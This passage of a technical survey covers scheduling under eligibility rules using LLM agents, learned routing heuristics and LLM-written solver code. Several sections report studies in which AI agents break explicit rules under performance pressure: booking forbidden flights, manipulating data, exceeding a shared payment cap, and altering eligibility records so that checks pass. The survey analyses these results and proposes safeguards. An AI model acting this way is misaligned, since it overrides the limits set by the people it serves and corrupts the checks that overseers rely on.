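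Agents can also record a possibility as a fact. Ma and colleagues gave a chain of agents the transcript of a meeting at which a finance manager tentatively supported a discount that nobody had approved. Of the 146 first summaries assessed, 137 left out how tentative the support was. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the firm had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. When two records conflicted, the agent combining them chose the version closer to a firm commitment 41 times out of 50 and never flagged the conflict. A scheduling agent could likewise record "Cho should pass on Friday" as "Cho: electrical, yes", and every later lookup would then return the wrong answer.

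A correct record can go out of date as well. If an agent reads Ana's licence status on Monday and the regulator suspends her on Wednesday, the old entry is still in the agent's context, with nothing to mark it as outdated. The agent therefore has to look up the status at each booking, and when it reschedules, it should look it up again for everyone who moves.

Current information doesn't ensure a valid schedule either. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 workflows of software tools that share limited computing capacity. Agents that were good at working out which steps depended on which were not reliably good at timing them within the limits, even when given the correct dependencies. Showing agents each step's resource needs reduced avoidable overloads, but the size of the reduction varied between models. These limits concern capacity, not eligibility, but a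 scheduling agent has to combine the two in the same way.

### Targets that conflict with the rule

Suppose the firm has promised a gas repair by 9:00. Ana is busy, and Cho is free. The agent has the rule and the current record, but following the rule means missing the target.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) first studied a milder version of this problem on a travel-planning benchmark. They lengthened its tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50 without feedback, and separately made the tools return occasional errors. Both changes lowered the share of constraints the agents met. Hard constraints such as the budget and room rules were more fragile than commonsense ones, so an itinerary could look sensible and still break an explicit requirement. An eligibility rule can be broken in the same way, since a roster with Cho on the gas visit looks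 ordinary to anyone who doesn't know her qualifications.

Later tests put the agent's rules in direct conflict with its goal in travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical setting. In one example, the agent may not book flights, but the traveller must reach Tokyo by 9:00 and the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the request was worded urgently, the agent tried the trains, found that none worked and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, it refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

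The table shows the average share of constraints followed and the share of goals reached. A justified refusal counts as success when the task is impossible.

| Model | Constraints followed, low pressure | Constraints followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
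| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success under pressure. GPT-4o did, but three of the five models followed fewer constraints and also reached fewer goals, so pressure may have just made the task harder for them. These are older models, and even the best followed only 71% of constraints under low pressure.

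Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions did not help GPT-4o under pressure, and neither did asking it to criticise its plan first. Jiang and Tang had more success by keeping urgent messages and tool failures away from the planning model. This raised Gemini's high-pressure score from 46.8% to 55.8%, though GPT-4o's rose by less than two points. A scheduling firm could similarly try using one model to talk to the anxious customer and another, which sees only the job and the records, to choose the worker.

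Newer models differ far more from one another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios in which an agent has to reach a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Nearly half are in healthcare and drug trials, and the rest include logistics, finance and personnel. The agent works through a command line and can take up to 50 steps. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only describes what depends on reaching it.

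A panel of four models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counted as a violation. Scores that models gave their own runs did not count. Li and colleagues say that other policy benchmarks, such as τ-Bench and SOPBench, mainly catch agents that misunderstand or forget a procedure, while their benchmark targets agents that understand a rule and break it anyway. The current results cover 12 models.

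| Model | Runs with a violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | Up to 8.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 7.8–26.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 10.0–33.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 13.8–37.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 16.2–42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 17.5–41.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 22.5–46.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 22.4–49.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 23.8–50.0% |
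| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 48.7–76.2% |

The best evidence that an agent can follow its rules under pressure comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which had no violations in 80 runs. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had a violation rate of 1.3%. Because the two versions of each scenario share most of their content, Li and colleagues count 40 independent cases instead of 80. Zero failures in 40 cases gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.81%. This bound applies to scenarios like these, which Li and colleagues built as a stress test, not to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. A firm's daily rate could be far lower, but these results can't show that it is below one in 10,000.

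A newer model isn't necessarily safer. The share of runs with rule violations rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Five of the nine model families improved, but none by more than chance could explain. Small changes in the setting also mattered. Agents manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the steps were nearly the same. A firm that tests its agent on planned maintenance therefore can't assume it will behave the same way on emergency calls.

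The models often recognised their violations afterwards. When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 that had committed violations called at least 82% of them unethical. A separate review by the same model could catch many bad bookings but would miss some. GPT-5.5 failed to identify three of its 17 violations.

Some agents altered the eligibility records. An ineligible assignment then passes any check that uses those records, even a correct table lookup. The scheduling agent should be able to read staff qualifications but not change them, and the checker should read a copy that the agent can't write to. If the agent finds an apparent error in a record, it can report the error to whoever maintains the records and treat the person as ineligible in the meantime.

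### A limit shared by several agents

A firm may also have several agents booking the same people. Ma and colleagues studied this with five customer-service agents, each of which could pay a customer up to $20 in compensation without approval. Company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. The cap was in a handbook that agents could search, but no software enforced it.

The total went over the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these every payment was within the paying agent's own limit. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and then the service-recovery agent read the new total and paid $15. Each of the ten models had at least two such failures in its six runs.

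In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap already had the earlier total in its context. Only six had searched the policy, and only one acknowledged the cap. Stronger performance targets raised failures from 21 to 26 out of 30, but the failure rate was high even under mild targets. The simulation rewarded overpaying, because compensation raised the customer's satisfaction score and checking the payment history used up time.

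A weekly hours limit can fail in the same way. Suppose Ana may work 40 hours a week, and separate agents book her for repairs, inspections and emergencies. Each agent may give one person up to 20 hours. If they book 16, 14 and 12 hours, each agent stays within its own limit, but Ana is booked for 42 hours. If k agents each have a limit of L, those limits guarantee only that the total is at most k·L, which is 60 hours here and was $100 in the study. The weekly limit also changes who is eligible during the week. Once Ana has 38 hours, she can't take a three-hour gas visit, although the qualification table still lists her for it.

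The firm could divide the 40 hours into fixed shares, such as 14 for repairs and 13 for each of the others. The total could then never exceed 40, but the repairs agent couldn't book its 16 hours even in a week with no emergencies.

A shared running total avoids this waste, but the agents must not read and update it in separate steps. If Ana has 34 hours and two agents check at the same moment, each can add a four-hour job and calculate a total of 38, when the true total is 42. The booking system has to test the limit and record the booking as one operation, so that the second request fails because the total is already 38.

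Ma and colleagues also tested whether changing the workflow could fix the failures. One AI agent diagnosed the problem from the record of a run, and another changed the workflow's controls without changing the participating models. The compensation total then stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs with one model, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 14%.

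## Learned heuristics for routing and scheduling

In Cao and colleagues' simulated factory, software filtered out every invalid action, and language-model agents chose among the rest about as well as simple dispatching rules. A learned heuristic keeps the filter but replaces the language model with a much smaller neural network trained on a single kind of problem. The factory scheduler SLAB, for example, has 28,834 parameters, while even small language models have billions. Such a network takes a table of jobs and machines or customers and vehicles as input, and can't read a planner's note. The most common design, a construction policy, builds a schedule one choice at a time.

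### How a policy builds a schedule

*LaT* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design for vehicle routing. The network's encoder runs once and turns each customer's location, demand and time window into a list of numbers. At each step, a decoder combines those numbers with the state of the current route, such as the last customer, the time and the remaining capacity, and gives each customer a score. A mask removes any customer whose visit would break a rule. The program turns the remaining scores into probabilities, then picks the most probable customer or draws one at random according to those probabilities. In staffing and factory problems, the network scores pairs, such as Ben with visit 2.

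Suppose the policy is filling visit 2, the electrical one, and scores Ana 2, Ben 1 and Cho 3. Each person's probability is proportional to e raised to their score, so without a mask Cho would get 67%, Ana 24% and Ben 9%. A mask built from the eligibility table sets Cho's probability to exactly zero, which leaves Ana with 73% and Ben with 27%. The policy then can't send Cho, however poorly the network is trained. This guarantee is as strong as leaving the variable x_C2 out of a formal model, and both depend on the table being correct.

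The mask still permits Ana, but choosing her leaves nobody who can do visit 1. With these scores, the policy chooses her 73% of the time. When it reaches visit 1, the mask rules out everyone, so the software has to leave the visit empty, undo an earlier assignment, or lift the mask and allow an ineligible choice.

Developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results instead of supplying correct answers. The policy builds N schedules for the same problem, and the program changes the network's parameters in the direction

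(1/N) Σ (c̄ − c_p) ∇ log π(τ_p),

where c_p is the cost of schedule τ_p, c̄ is the average cost, and π(τ_p) is the probability of the schedule, the product of the probabilities of its steps. If three schedules need 90, 100 and 110 minutes of driving, the update makes the choices in the 90-minute schedule more likely and those in the 110-minute one less likely. Each *LaT* model practised on 100 million random problems.

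The mask enforces the eligibility table, so the policy doesn't have to learn it, but the policy still has to learn to avoid dead ends. Training with a large penalty for uncovered visits will teach it to save Ana for visit 1, but this only makes dead ends rarer.

### Rules that a one-step mask misses

Time windows create the same kind of problem. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a starting point and three stops. After the first stop, the vehicle can reach either of the other two in time, but if it goes to the one that closes later, it will reach the other too late. An exact mask would permit a stop only if a valid route could still follow, but checking this is NP-hard when one vehicle must visit every stop within its time window.

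Eligibility alone is easier to handle. When each person does at most one visit, a program or a runtime shield can test every choice with bipartite matching. The exact mask becomes impractical when eligibility combines with travel, time windows or varying job lengths. Researchers have tried four workarounds, nearly always for time windows and other routing rules rather than eligibility.

One approach is to add a penalty for constraint violations to the cost during training. Bi and colleagues add two terms to the route length, the number of late stops and the total lateness multiplied by a fixed weight. This teaches the policy to avoid lateness but does not guarantee that it will.

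They also use a mask that looks one step ahead and blocks any choice that would make a remaining stop unreachable. In the three-visit example, such a mask would stop Ana from taking visit 2 or visit 3, because either choice leaves nobody for visit 1. It would not stop Ben from taking visit 3, because visits 1 and 2 would each still have an eligible person, even though Ana would be the only one for both. Looking two steps ahead would catch this mistake, but other problems need more steps. On hard problems with 100 stops, a second step reduced the share of problems without a feasible route from 16.3% to 12.9%, but raised the running time for 10,000 problems from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

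*LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy backtrack. When no permitted choice remains, the program undoes the last step, forbids that choice there, and has the policy choose again. If Ben is on visit 3, the look-ahead mask finds no safe choice for visit 1, so the program removes Ben from visit 3 and the policy picks Cho. Li and colleagues proved that every route is feasible if a feasible route exists and the program can backtrack without limit. In practice they limit the number of backtracks, after which the program lifts the mask and permits any unvisited stop so that the policy can finish the route. A staffing system should leave the visit empty instead, because lifting an eligibility mask would allow Cho to do electrical work.

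The fourth method accepts flawed schedules and repairs them. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces construct-and-refine, in which a policy builds several routes and a second module makes five to 20 changes to the most promising ones. For the three visits, the policy might start with Ana, Cho and Ben, which wrongly puts Cho on the electrical visit. Swapping Ben and Cho would fix it. The researchers train both modules together. The policy learns from the best repaired routes and also gets a reward for variety, which gives the second module different starting points.

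Joint training accounts for most of the gain in feasibility. On hard problems with 50 stops, the look-ahead policy alone left 2.67% of problems without a feasible route. Adding a separately trained refinement module reduced this only to 2.59%, while training the policy and module jointly reduced it to 0.00%.

### Speed and reliability on hard routes

The table shows the methods' results in tests by Bi and colleagues in 2026, on 10,000 hard problems of each size in which one vehicle must visit every stop within its time window. LKH-3 is a classical program that repeatedly improves a route using hand-designed rules, and POMO is a widely used construction policy. The gap compares each method's route length with that of the long LKH-3 run, on problems both solved.

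| Method | No feasible route, 50 stops | No feasible route, 100 stops | Gap, 100 stops | Total time, 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 0.13% | Reference | 1.4 days |
| LKH-3, 100 trials | 11.88% | 31.05% | 0.10% | 27 min |
| Google OR-Tools | 65.72% | 97.45% | 0.03% | 12 min |
| POMO, ordinary mask | 100% | 100% | None | 14 s |
| POMO with penalty | 37.27% | 38.22% | 1.96% | 14 s |
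| Penalty and look-ahead mask | 2.67% | 6.96% | 1.22% | 32 s |
| Construct-and-refine, 20 changes | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.15% | 2.4 min |

An ordinary mask, which enforces each time window only at the next step, failed on every problem. Construct-and-refine failed on two of the 10,000 larger problems, and LKH-3 failed on 13. Construct-and-refine's routes were slightly longer than LKH-3's, but it took minutes instead of more than a day. It had no failures at 50 stops, but by the rule of three, this supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 problems of this kind.

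*LMask* had equally low failure rates on its own set of hard problems, finding a feasible route for every problem at both sizes. Its routes were 0.10% and 0.21% longer than those of PyVRP, a classical routing program, but it took 6 and 18 seconds for the whole test set, while PyVRP took 1.7 and 4.3 hours. Backtracking alone was not enough, since two simple heuristics that could also backtrack failed on at least 99.8% of the hard problems.

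The policies produce several routes for each problem, usually by solving rotated and mirrored copies of the map, and a problem counts as solved if any route is feasible. This helps only if a checker picks out the feasible route. In the 2024 tests, 31.5% of the look-ahead policy's individual routes on the hardest problems were infeasible, about twice the share of problems for which it found no feasible route.

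Learned policies get much of their speed from solving thousands of problems at once on a graphics processor, but a firm that plans one route needs to know how long one route takes. In 2024, Bi and colleagues gave LKH-3 the same time per problem as their look-ahead policy. With 0.9 seconds for a hard problem with 100 stops, LKH-3 failed to find a feasible route 97.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the best version of the policy. On easy and medium problems, LKH-3 always found a feasible route within the same limit, and its routes were shorter. With its default settings, LKH-3 took about 3.2 minutes per hard problem and failed on only 0.07%. A learned policy might therefore help a dispatcher who must replan within a second, but one who can wait a few minutes has little reason to switch from LKH-3.

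Starting from a learned policy's routes can also help the classical program. Under one fixed time limit, LKH-3 failed on 60.7% of hard 50-stop problems when it started from random routes and on 0.2% when it started from the look-ahead policy's routes.

Learned methods are less reliable on problems unlike those they were trained on. In the 2026 tests, a look-ahead policy trained on tight time windows failed on 4.6% of problems with tight windows, while one trained on loose windows failed on 31.4%. Construct-and-refine, also trained on loose windows, failed on 3.5%. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), similarly lists feasibility guarantees, changes of scale and unfamiliar combinations of constraints as weaknesses of learned solvers. A firm that loses several qualified people should test its policy on problems with the smaller staff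 before relying on it.

These results concern feasibility in general, because a single vehicle serves every customer. The closest case to eligibility is a ship whose load grows from port to port. It can enter a port only if its load is within that port's limit, so it may lose access to some ports partway through its route. On the hardest version with 100 ports, *LMask* failed on 0.26% of problems and the look-ahead policy on 21.65%. LKH-3 failed on none but took 15.8 hours for the set, and the routes from *LMask* were 4.3% longer than those from LKH-3.

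### Routes with several vehicles

Time windows cause fewer dead ends when there are several vehicles. Bi and colleagues noted in 2024 that if one route can no longer reach a customer in time, another vehicle can set out from the depot at time zero. This works only if the other vehicle is allowed to serve the customer. If only one truck fits in the customer's yard, a dead end is still possible.

The multi-vehicle tests mostly leave out restrictions on which vehicles may serve which customers. *LaT* covers 16 kinds of routing problem, built from rules on capacity, route length, time windows, return pickups and whether vehicles must come back to the depot, but none of them includes such a restriction. Learned solvers such as *Vehicle-as-Prompt* (2026) handle mixed fleets, but a mixed fleet can still allow every vehicle to serve every customer.

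On multi-vehicle problems that combine capacity, return pickups, route length and time windows, a strict mask removed more than 60% of customers at each step, and the policy learned poorly. Construct-and-refine removed the strict masks and penalised breaches instead. With 100 customers, the same policy's routes went from 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools to 1.6% shorter, and every problem still ended with a feasible plan. A planner might accept penalties instead of a mask for a rule on route length, but a licence rule should keep its mask, even if that lowers quality somewhat.

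### Factories with eligible machines

Flexible job shop scheduling is a direct test of eligibility constraints. *SLAB* (Zhang, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) schedules production in factories that make room-sized building modules. Each module goes through about 22 operations, such as casting, waterproofing and painting, on 25 stations. After some operations the module has to cure or dry for 12 to 48 hours, while the station is free for other work. Its policy scores only pairs of an operation and an eligible station, so it can't choose an ineligible station.

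It can't reach a dead end either, because the orders have no deadlines and an operation can always wait until an eligible station is free. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would change if an operation had to start within a maximum time after the previous one. That time could run out while every eligible station was busy, and a one-step mask can't prevent that.

The table shows the average time to finish an order, in hours. CP-SAT ran on four processor cores, with a time limit of 300 seconds for each order of up to 30 modules and 600 seconds for each larger order.

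| Method | 10 modules | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 216.0 | 265.1 | 324.9 | 449.0 | 620.3 |
| CP-SAT from scratch | 203.2 | 253.7 | 318.9 | 464.2 | 724.5 |
| CP-SAT, started from shortest job first | 203.2 | 253.4 | 318.5 | 444.1 | 617.1 |
| Learned policy | 211.3 | 255.0 | 308.7 | 414.9 | 570.3 |
| CP-SAT, started from the policy's schedule | Not run | Not run | Not run | 409.4 | 563.9 |

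The exact solver, CP-SAT, produced better schedules than the policy at 10 and 20 modules, but the policy did better from 30 modules, or about 660 operations. At 80 modules, CP-SAT from scratch did worse than the simple rule, while the policy took 13 seconds on one core. On a sample of the large orders, CP-SAT did not match the policy even with half an hour of solver time. The best schedules came from having CP-SAT improve the policy's schedule, which gained about another 1%. Combining them this way gives a planner the policy's speed and the solver's check of every constraint in the formal model.

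All the processing times and waits are estimates, because the Singapore guidebook that Zhang and colleagues used gives the order of operations but no durations. The point at which the policy starts to outperform the solver could therefore differ in a real factory.

The study also tested three networks trained without the waits, using a program to shift their schedules afterwards until every wait held. The repaired schedules were 42% to 133% longer than those the same networks built while following the waits. Each delay pushed back every module queued behind it. The rule was about timing, but correcting an eligibility breach late can have a similar knock-on effect if the only qualified person already has a full day.

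Other learned heuristics start with a complete schedule and improve it. *Learning Memory-Enhanced Improvement Heuristics for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents MIStar, whose network picks an operation that is delaying the finish and moves it to a place in the queue of another compatible machine. A mask removes the infeasible moves, so every intermediate schedule is valid. The table gives the gap to the best known schedules on three public sets of 40 problems each, which differ in how many machines can run each operation. The last column is for DANIEL, a construction policy that builds each schedule in one pass.

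| Machines per operation | OR-Tools | MIStar | DANIEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 0.01% | 6.83% | 14.34% |
| More | 0.16% | 2.37% | 11.84% |
| Most | −0.01% | 0.24% | 4.97% |
| Average time | 11–23 min | About 85 s | 0.5 s |

As the eligibility rules got stricter, the learned methods fell further behind the solver, which stayed close to optimal throughout. One reason may be that when most machines can do most jobs, many choices lead to good schedules. The networks also trained on small problems with a different mix of eligible machines, which may have contributed. A hospital with scarce skills is more like the first row than the third.

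On much larger problems, OR-Tools had an hour and MIStar usually ran for 10 to 16 minutes. MIStar's schedules were still 3% to 11% longer with 50 jobs on 15 machines, 60 jobs on 15 machines and 100 jobs on 10 machines. With 50 jobs on 30 machines, OR-Tools found no feasible schedule. The results list this as "infeasible", but it should be "unknown", because these problems do have valid schedules. A simple dispatching rule would have given the solver a valid starting point almost at once, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where CP-SAT handled about 1,760 operations.

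### Projects with maximum delays

Learned methods did worse when valid schedules were scarce. *On the use of ML and LLM for hard scheduling problems*, by Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch of Airbus, studies projects in which tasks share limited resources and some must start within a set interval after others. For example, a second coat of paint might have to go on between two and seven hours after the first. In this problem, called RCPSP/Max, even finding one feasible schedule can be very hard.

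In the first experiment, a language model wrote scheduling programs, a test program scored them on small projects, and the model revised the best ones over hundreds of rounds. The programs eventually solved more than half of the small training projects but none of the larger ones. Turning the maximum delays into penalties didn't help, because the programs usually ended without a feasible schedule. When the researchers let the language model choose and tune an existing solver, it settled on CP-SAT and did no better than their own formal model. The system's log shows that the programs moved from naive placement to greedy rules and then to randomised search, so the process mostly rebuilt decades-old methods.

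In the second experiment, a neural network learned to rank tasks from schedules that CP-SAT had produced for 1,169 projects. A separate program then inserted the tasks in that order and tried to repair any violations of the required delays. On 1,351 other projects, the network's ranking led to better schedules than the best of seven standard ranking rules did with the same repairs. CP-SAT still found a better schedule in less time on most projects. The repaired schedules also often failed the final check, so the network had learned the rough order of the work but not the strict timing.

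The results were less clear for multi-mode projects, where the planner also chooses how to do each task. In one test, CP-SAT couldn't match the network's schedule within 30 minutes on 257 projects. Another test used the 50 largest projects of a benchmark with a 60-second limit. There, the network's schedules were on average 38% worse than the best found, while the best CP-SAT setup was 0.7% worse and a plain one 13.5% worse. The network answered in 0.9 seconds and was competitive with the solvers only at about that point. Given the gap between the two CP-SAT setups, some of the disagreement between the tests may come from how well the formal model suited the solver.

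Programs written by language models did well on one task, packing items into bins when some items can't share a bin. One program came within 0.3% of the best result in under a hundredth of a second, while two CP-SAT setups failed on 26 problems. Opening another bin always makes it easy to find a valid packing, so the challenge is finding a good one. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch think the approach is most promising for problems like this one, which have many valid solutions. A roster has many valid solutions if almost everyone can do almost every job, but not if it depends on two licensed engineers.

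None of these experiments measured eligibility by itself.

### Rules learned from past plans

All the methods so far start from a known rule. Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, tried to learn rules that nobody had written down. Their partner, a Canadian forestry company, runs about 110 trucks between more than 900 forest blocks and 50 mills. Its planners spent one to two hours a day correcting the solver's plans by hand. One of the five rules in the study is a true eligibility rule, which bars certain trucks from a certain block.

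The researchers trained predictors on pairs of original and corrected plans. For each possible trip by a given truck on a given day, a predictor estimates how likely the trip is to appear in the corrected plan. The Gurobi solver then minimises transport cost plus a penalty, λ, for each unit by which the plan departs from the predictions.

On 20 test weeks, every plan followed every rule with all four predictors, including a plain linear regression. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain that this comes from the penalty and is weak evidence of the predictors' quality. Suppose a predictor gives a barred trip a value of 0.1. Including the trip adds a penalty of 0.9λ and leaving it out adds 0.1λ, a difference of 0.8λ. At λ = 200, which was enough for all five rules, the solver would include the trip only if it saved more than 160 in transport costs. With a large enough λ, even a mediocre predictor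 will keep barred trips out, as long as it gives them values below 0.5. If it gave a barred trip 0.7, a larger λ would favour including it.

For the truck rule, predicting with linear regression raised transport cost by 0.63% compared with a solver that had the rules from the start, while a neural network that uses the layout of the routes raised it by 0.08%. With all five rules at once, a combination of the predictors added the least cost, 1.64%, but raised the average solving time from about 10 minutes to 17.

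These results are also cleaner than real records would give. The company's planners don't always log their changes, and they mix fixed rules with reactions to road closures and breakdowns. The researchers therefore generated the corrected plans by adding each rule to the formal model and solving it again, and the planners confirmed that these plans looked realistic. Twenty test weeks are too few to rule out occasional breaches.

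A learned penalty, even a high one, makes eligibility a soft constraint, because a large enough saving can outweigh it. If a planner knows that a truck can't enter a block, deleting the variables for those trips takes less computation and guarantees that the truck won't be assigned to them. Predictors would be more useful for proposing rules to the planners, who could confirm each one before it is added to the eligibility table.

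## Language models that write the problem for a solver

A solver can enforce an eligibility rule only after someone has written the rule as a constraint, and many planners don't know how to do that. A language model can write the formal model for them. The work then goes through five steps:

1. The planner describes the staff, the jobs and the rules in ordinary words.
2. The language model turns the description into a formal model, usually as a short program that calls a solver such as CP-SAT or Gurobi.
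3. The solver searches for the best schedule.
4. The program prints the schedule.
5. A checker tests the schedule against the source data.

The language model still has to state the rules correctly, but the solver searches for a schedule that satisfies all of them, so the model can't run into a dead end while building one. The solver's guarantee covers only this search. The model writes the rules one token at a time, so it can misread an eligibility table just as it can when it writes the schedule itself.

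### One missing line

Suppose the firm with three visits wants to minimise driving time. The language model creates all nine yes/no variables. The eligibility table requires three lines, x_B1 = 0, x_C1 = 0 and x_C2 = 0, but the language model omits x_C1 = 0, the line that keeps Cho off the gas visit. Three schedules satisfy the resulting formal model.

| Visit 1 (gas) | Visit 2 (electrical) | Visit 3 (general) | Driving time | Valid? |
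|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cho | 100 min | Yes |
| Cho | Ana | Ben | 85 min | No |
| Cho | Ben | Ana | 70 min | No |

The solver returns the last schedule with the status "optimal". That status is correct for the formal model the solver received, but the schedule sends an unlicensed worker to a gas boiler. Removing a constraint can only add possible schedules, and the solver will choose an invalid one whenever it saves time.

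The error can also go unnoticed. If Cho's drive to the gas visit took 60 minutes instead of 25, the two invalid schedules would take 120 and 105 minutes. The solver would then return the valid schedule, and the planner would have no sign that a rule was missing until the addresses changed.

The way the language model writes the eligibility rules affects which mistakes are dangerous. If it lists the people permitted to do each visit, and the program creates variables only for them, omitting an eligible person only removes an option. For example, leaving Ben off the list for visit 2 makes the problem infeasible, which the planner will notice. An ineligible assignment is possible only if the model lists someone who isn't eligible. If the model lists forbidden pairs instead, any pair it omits becomes a permitted assignment. A program that uses permitted lists should reject any visit without one,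 so that a missing list never means "anyone".

### Solver code on 300 problems

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, compared direct answers with solver code on 300 SCHEDBench problems, made up of 100 job shops, 100 single-mode projects and 100 multi-mode projects, all in varied wording. For solver code, each of 13 models received a guide to CP-SAT's main constraints and wrote one Python program per problem, with no chance to correct it. CP-SAT had 240 seconds to search. A checker then tested the printed schedule against the original data, ignoring the solver's status.

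The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns split the solver-code failures into programs that produced no readable schedule and programs that ran but returned either no solution or a schedule that broke a rule.

| Model | Feasible, direct | Feasible, solver code | No readable schedule | Ran, but no valid schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
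| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 24.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 19.3% | 33.3% | 12.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 23.7% | 21.7% | 62.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% | 12.0% | 74.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.3% | 1.0% | 92.0% | 7.0% |

Ten of the 13 models did better with solver code and three did worse. The changes ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to a gain of 52 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's small loss could be due to chance. With the solver, the median gap between its feasible schedules and the best known ones fell from 36.7% to zero.

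Most of Gemini 3 Flash Preview's failures were easy to notice because they left the planner with no schedule. GPT-5.5's programs nearly always ran, but 41.7% of its attempts ended without a valid schedule. The published results don't show how many of these were invalid schedules and how many were runs in which CP-SAT found no schedule.

None of this measures eligibility directly. The checker classifies constraint violations as ordering, machine overlap, resource capacity or missing activities, and only the multi-mode projects offer any choice of resources.

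Solver code did badly on nurse rosters, where the model does choose who works. In a separate experiment with SCHEDBench, Sharma and Sharma had nine models write solver code for 470 problems. The table compares the nine models' average feasibility rates with and without a solver.

| Type of problem | Direct answer | Solver code |
|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 8.7% | 46.0% |
| Project, single-mode | 1.6% | 5.7% |
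| Project, multi-mode | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Nurse rosters (competition) | 63.0% | 23.9% |
| Nurse rosters (NSPLib) | 20.3% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 solved none of the 100 job shops when it answered directly and all of them when it wrote code, but writing code lowered its success rate on the competition rosters from 56.5% to 44.9%. One likely reason is that those rosters have only two hard constraints and a long list of penalties. A direct answer can ignore the penalties and still count as feasible, while a program that tries to include them all has many more chances to go wrong.

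*ASTOR* reports the opposite result on 15 nurse rosters. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a larger reasoning budget, wrote Gurobi code that met every hard constraint on all 15 and reached the best possible score on nine. When it wrote the rosters directly, only two were feasible. The 15 successes suggest that the poor SCHEDBench results come from the models and instructions in that test, not from rostering itself, though a sample this small is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

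### A small language with a fixed compiler

A language model writing in a general programming language can make many mistakes unrelated to the schedule, such as mistyping a command or declaring a variable incorrectly. Sharma and Sharma therefore designed SDDL, a language with seven statements. Two declare tasks and resources, four state hard constraints, and the last, `penalize`, sets the objective. A compiler always translates the same statements into the same CP-SAT model.

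The language model must list every task with its duration, the resources it needs, and any tasks that come before it. The model never declares solver variables. For example, it writes `before("a", "b")`, and the compiler adds the constraint that b cannot start until a has ended.

SDDL has a `machine` property, but it names one fixed machine. To offer a choice, the model has to list one mode per eligible worker or machine. The three visits, at an hour each, would look like this:

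```
resource("ana", total=1)
resource("ben", total=1)
resource("cho", total=1)
task("v1", label="Visit 1", duration=60, consumes={"ana": 1})
task("v2", label="Visit 2", modes=[
  {"duration": 60, "consumes": {"ana": 1}},
  {"duration": 60, "consumes": {"ben": 1}}])
task("v3", label="Visit 3", modes=[
  {"duration": 60, "consumes": {"ana": 1}},
  {"duration": 60, "consumes": {"ben": 1}},
  {"duration": 60, "consumes": {"cho": 1}}])
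penalize("makespan", weight=1)
```

Here `total=1` means each person can do only one visit. A machine that can do several jobs one after another would have `capacity=1` instead, and its modes would use `demands` in place of `consumes`. The solver must choose exactly one mode per task, so Cho can't do visit 1 or 2. The objective, `makespan`, is the time when the last visit ends. SDDL has no measure for driving time, so the firm would have to add one to the compiler.

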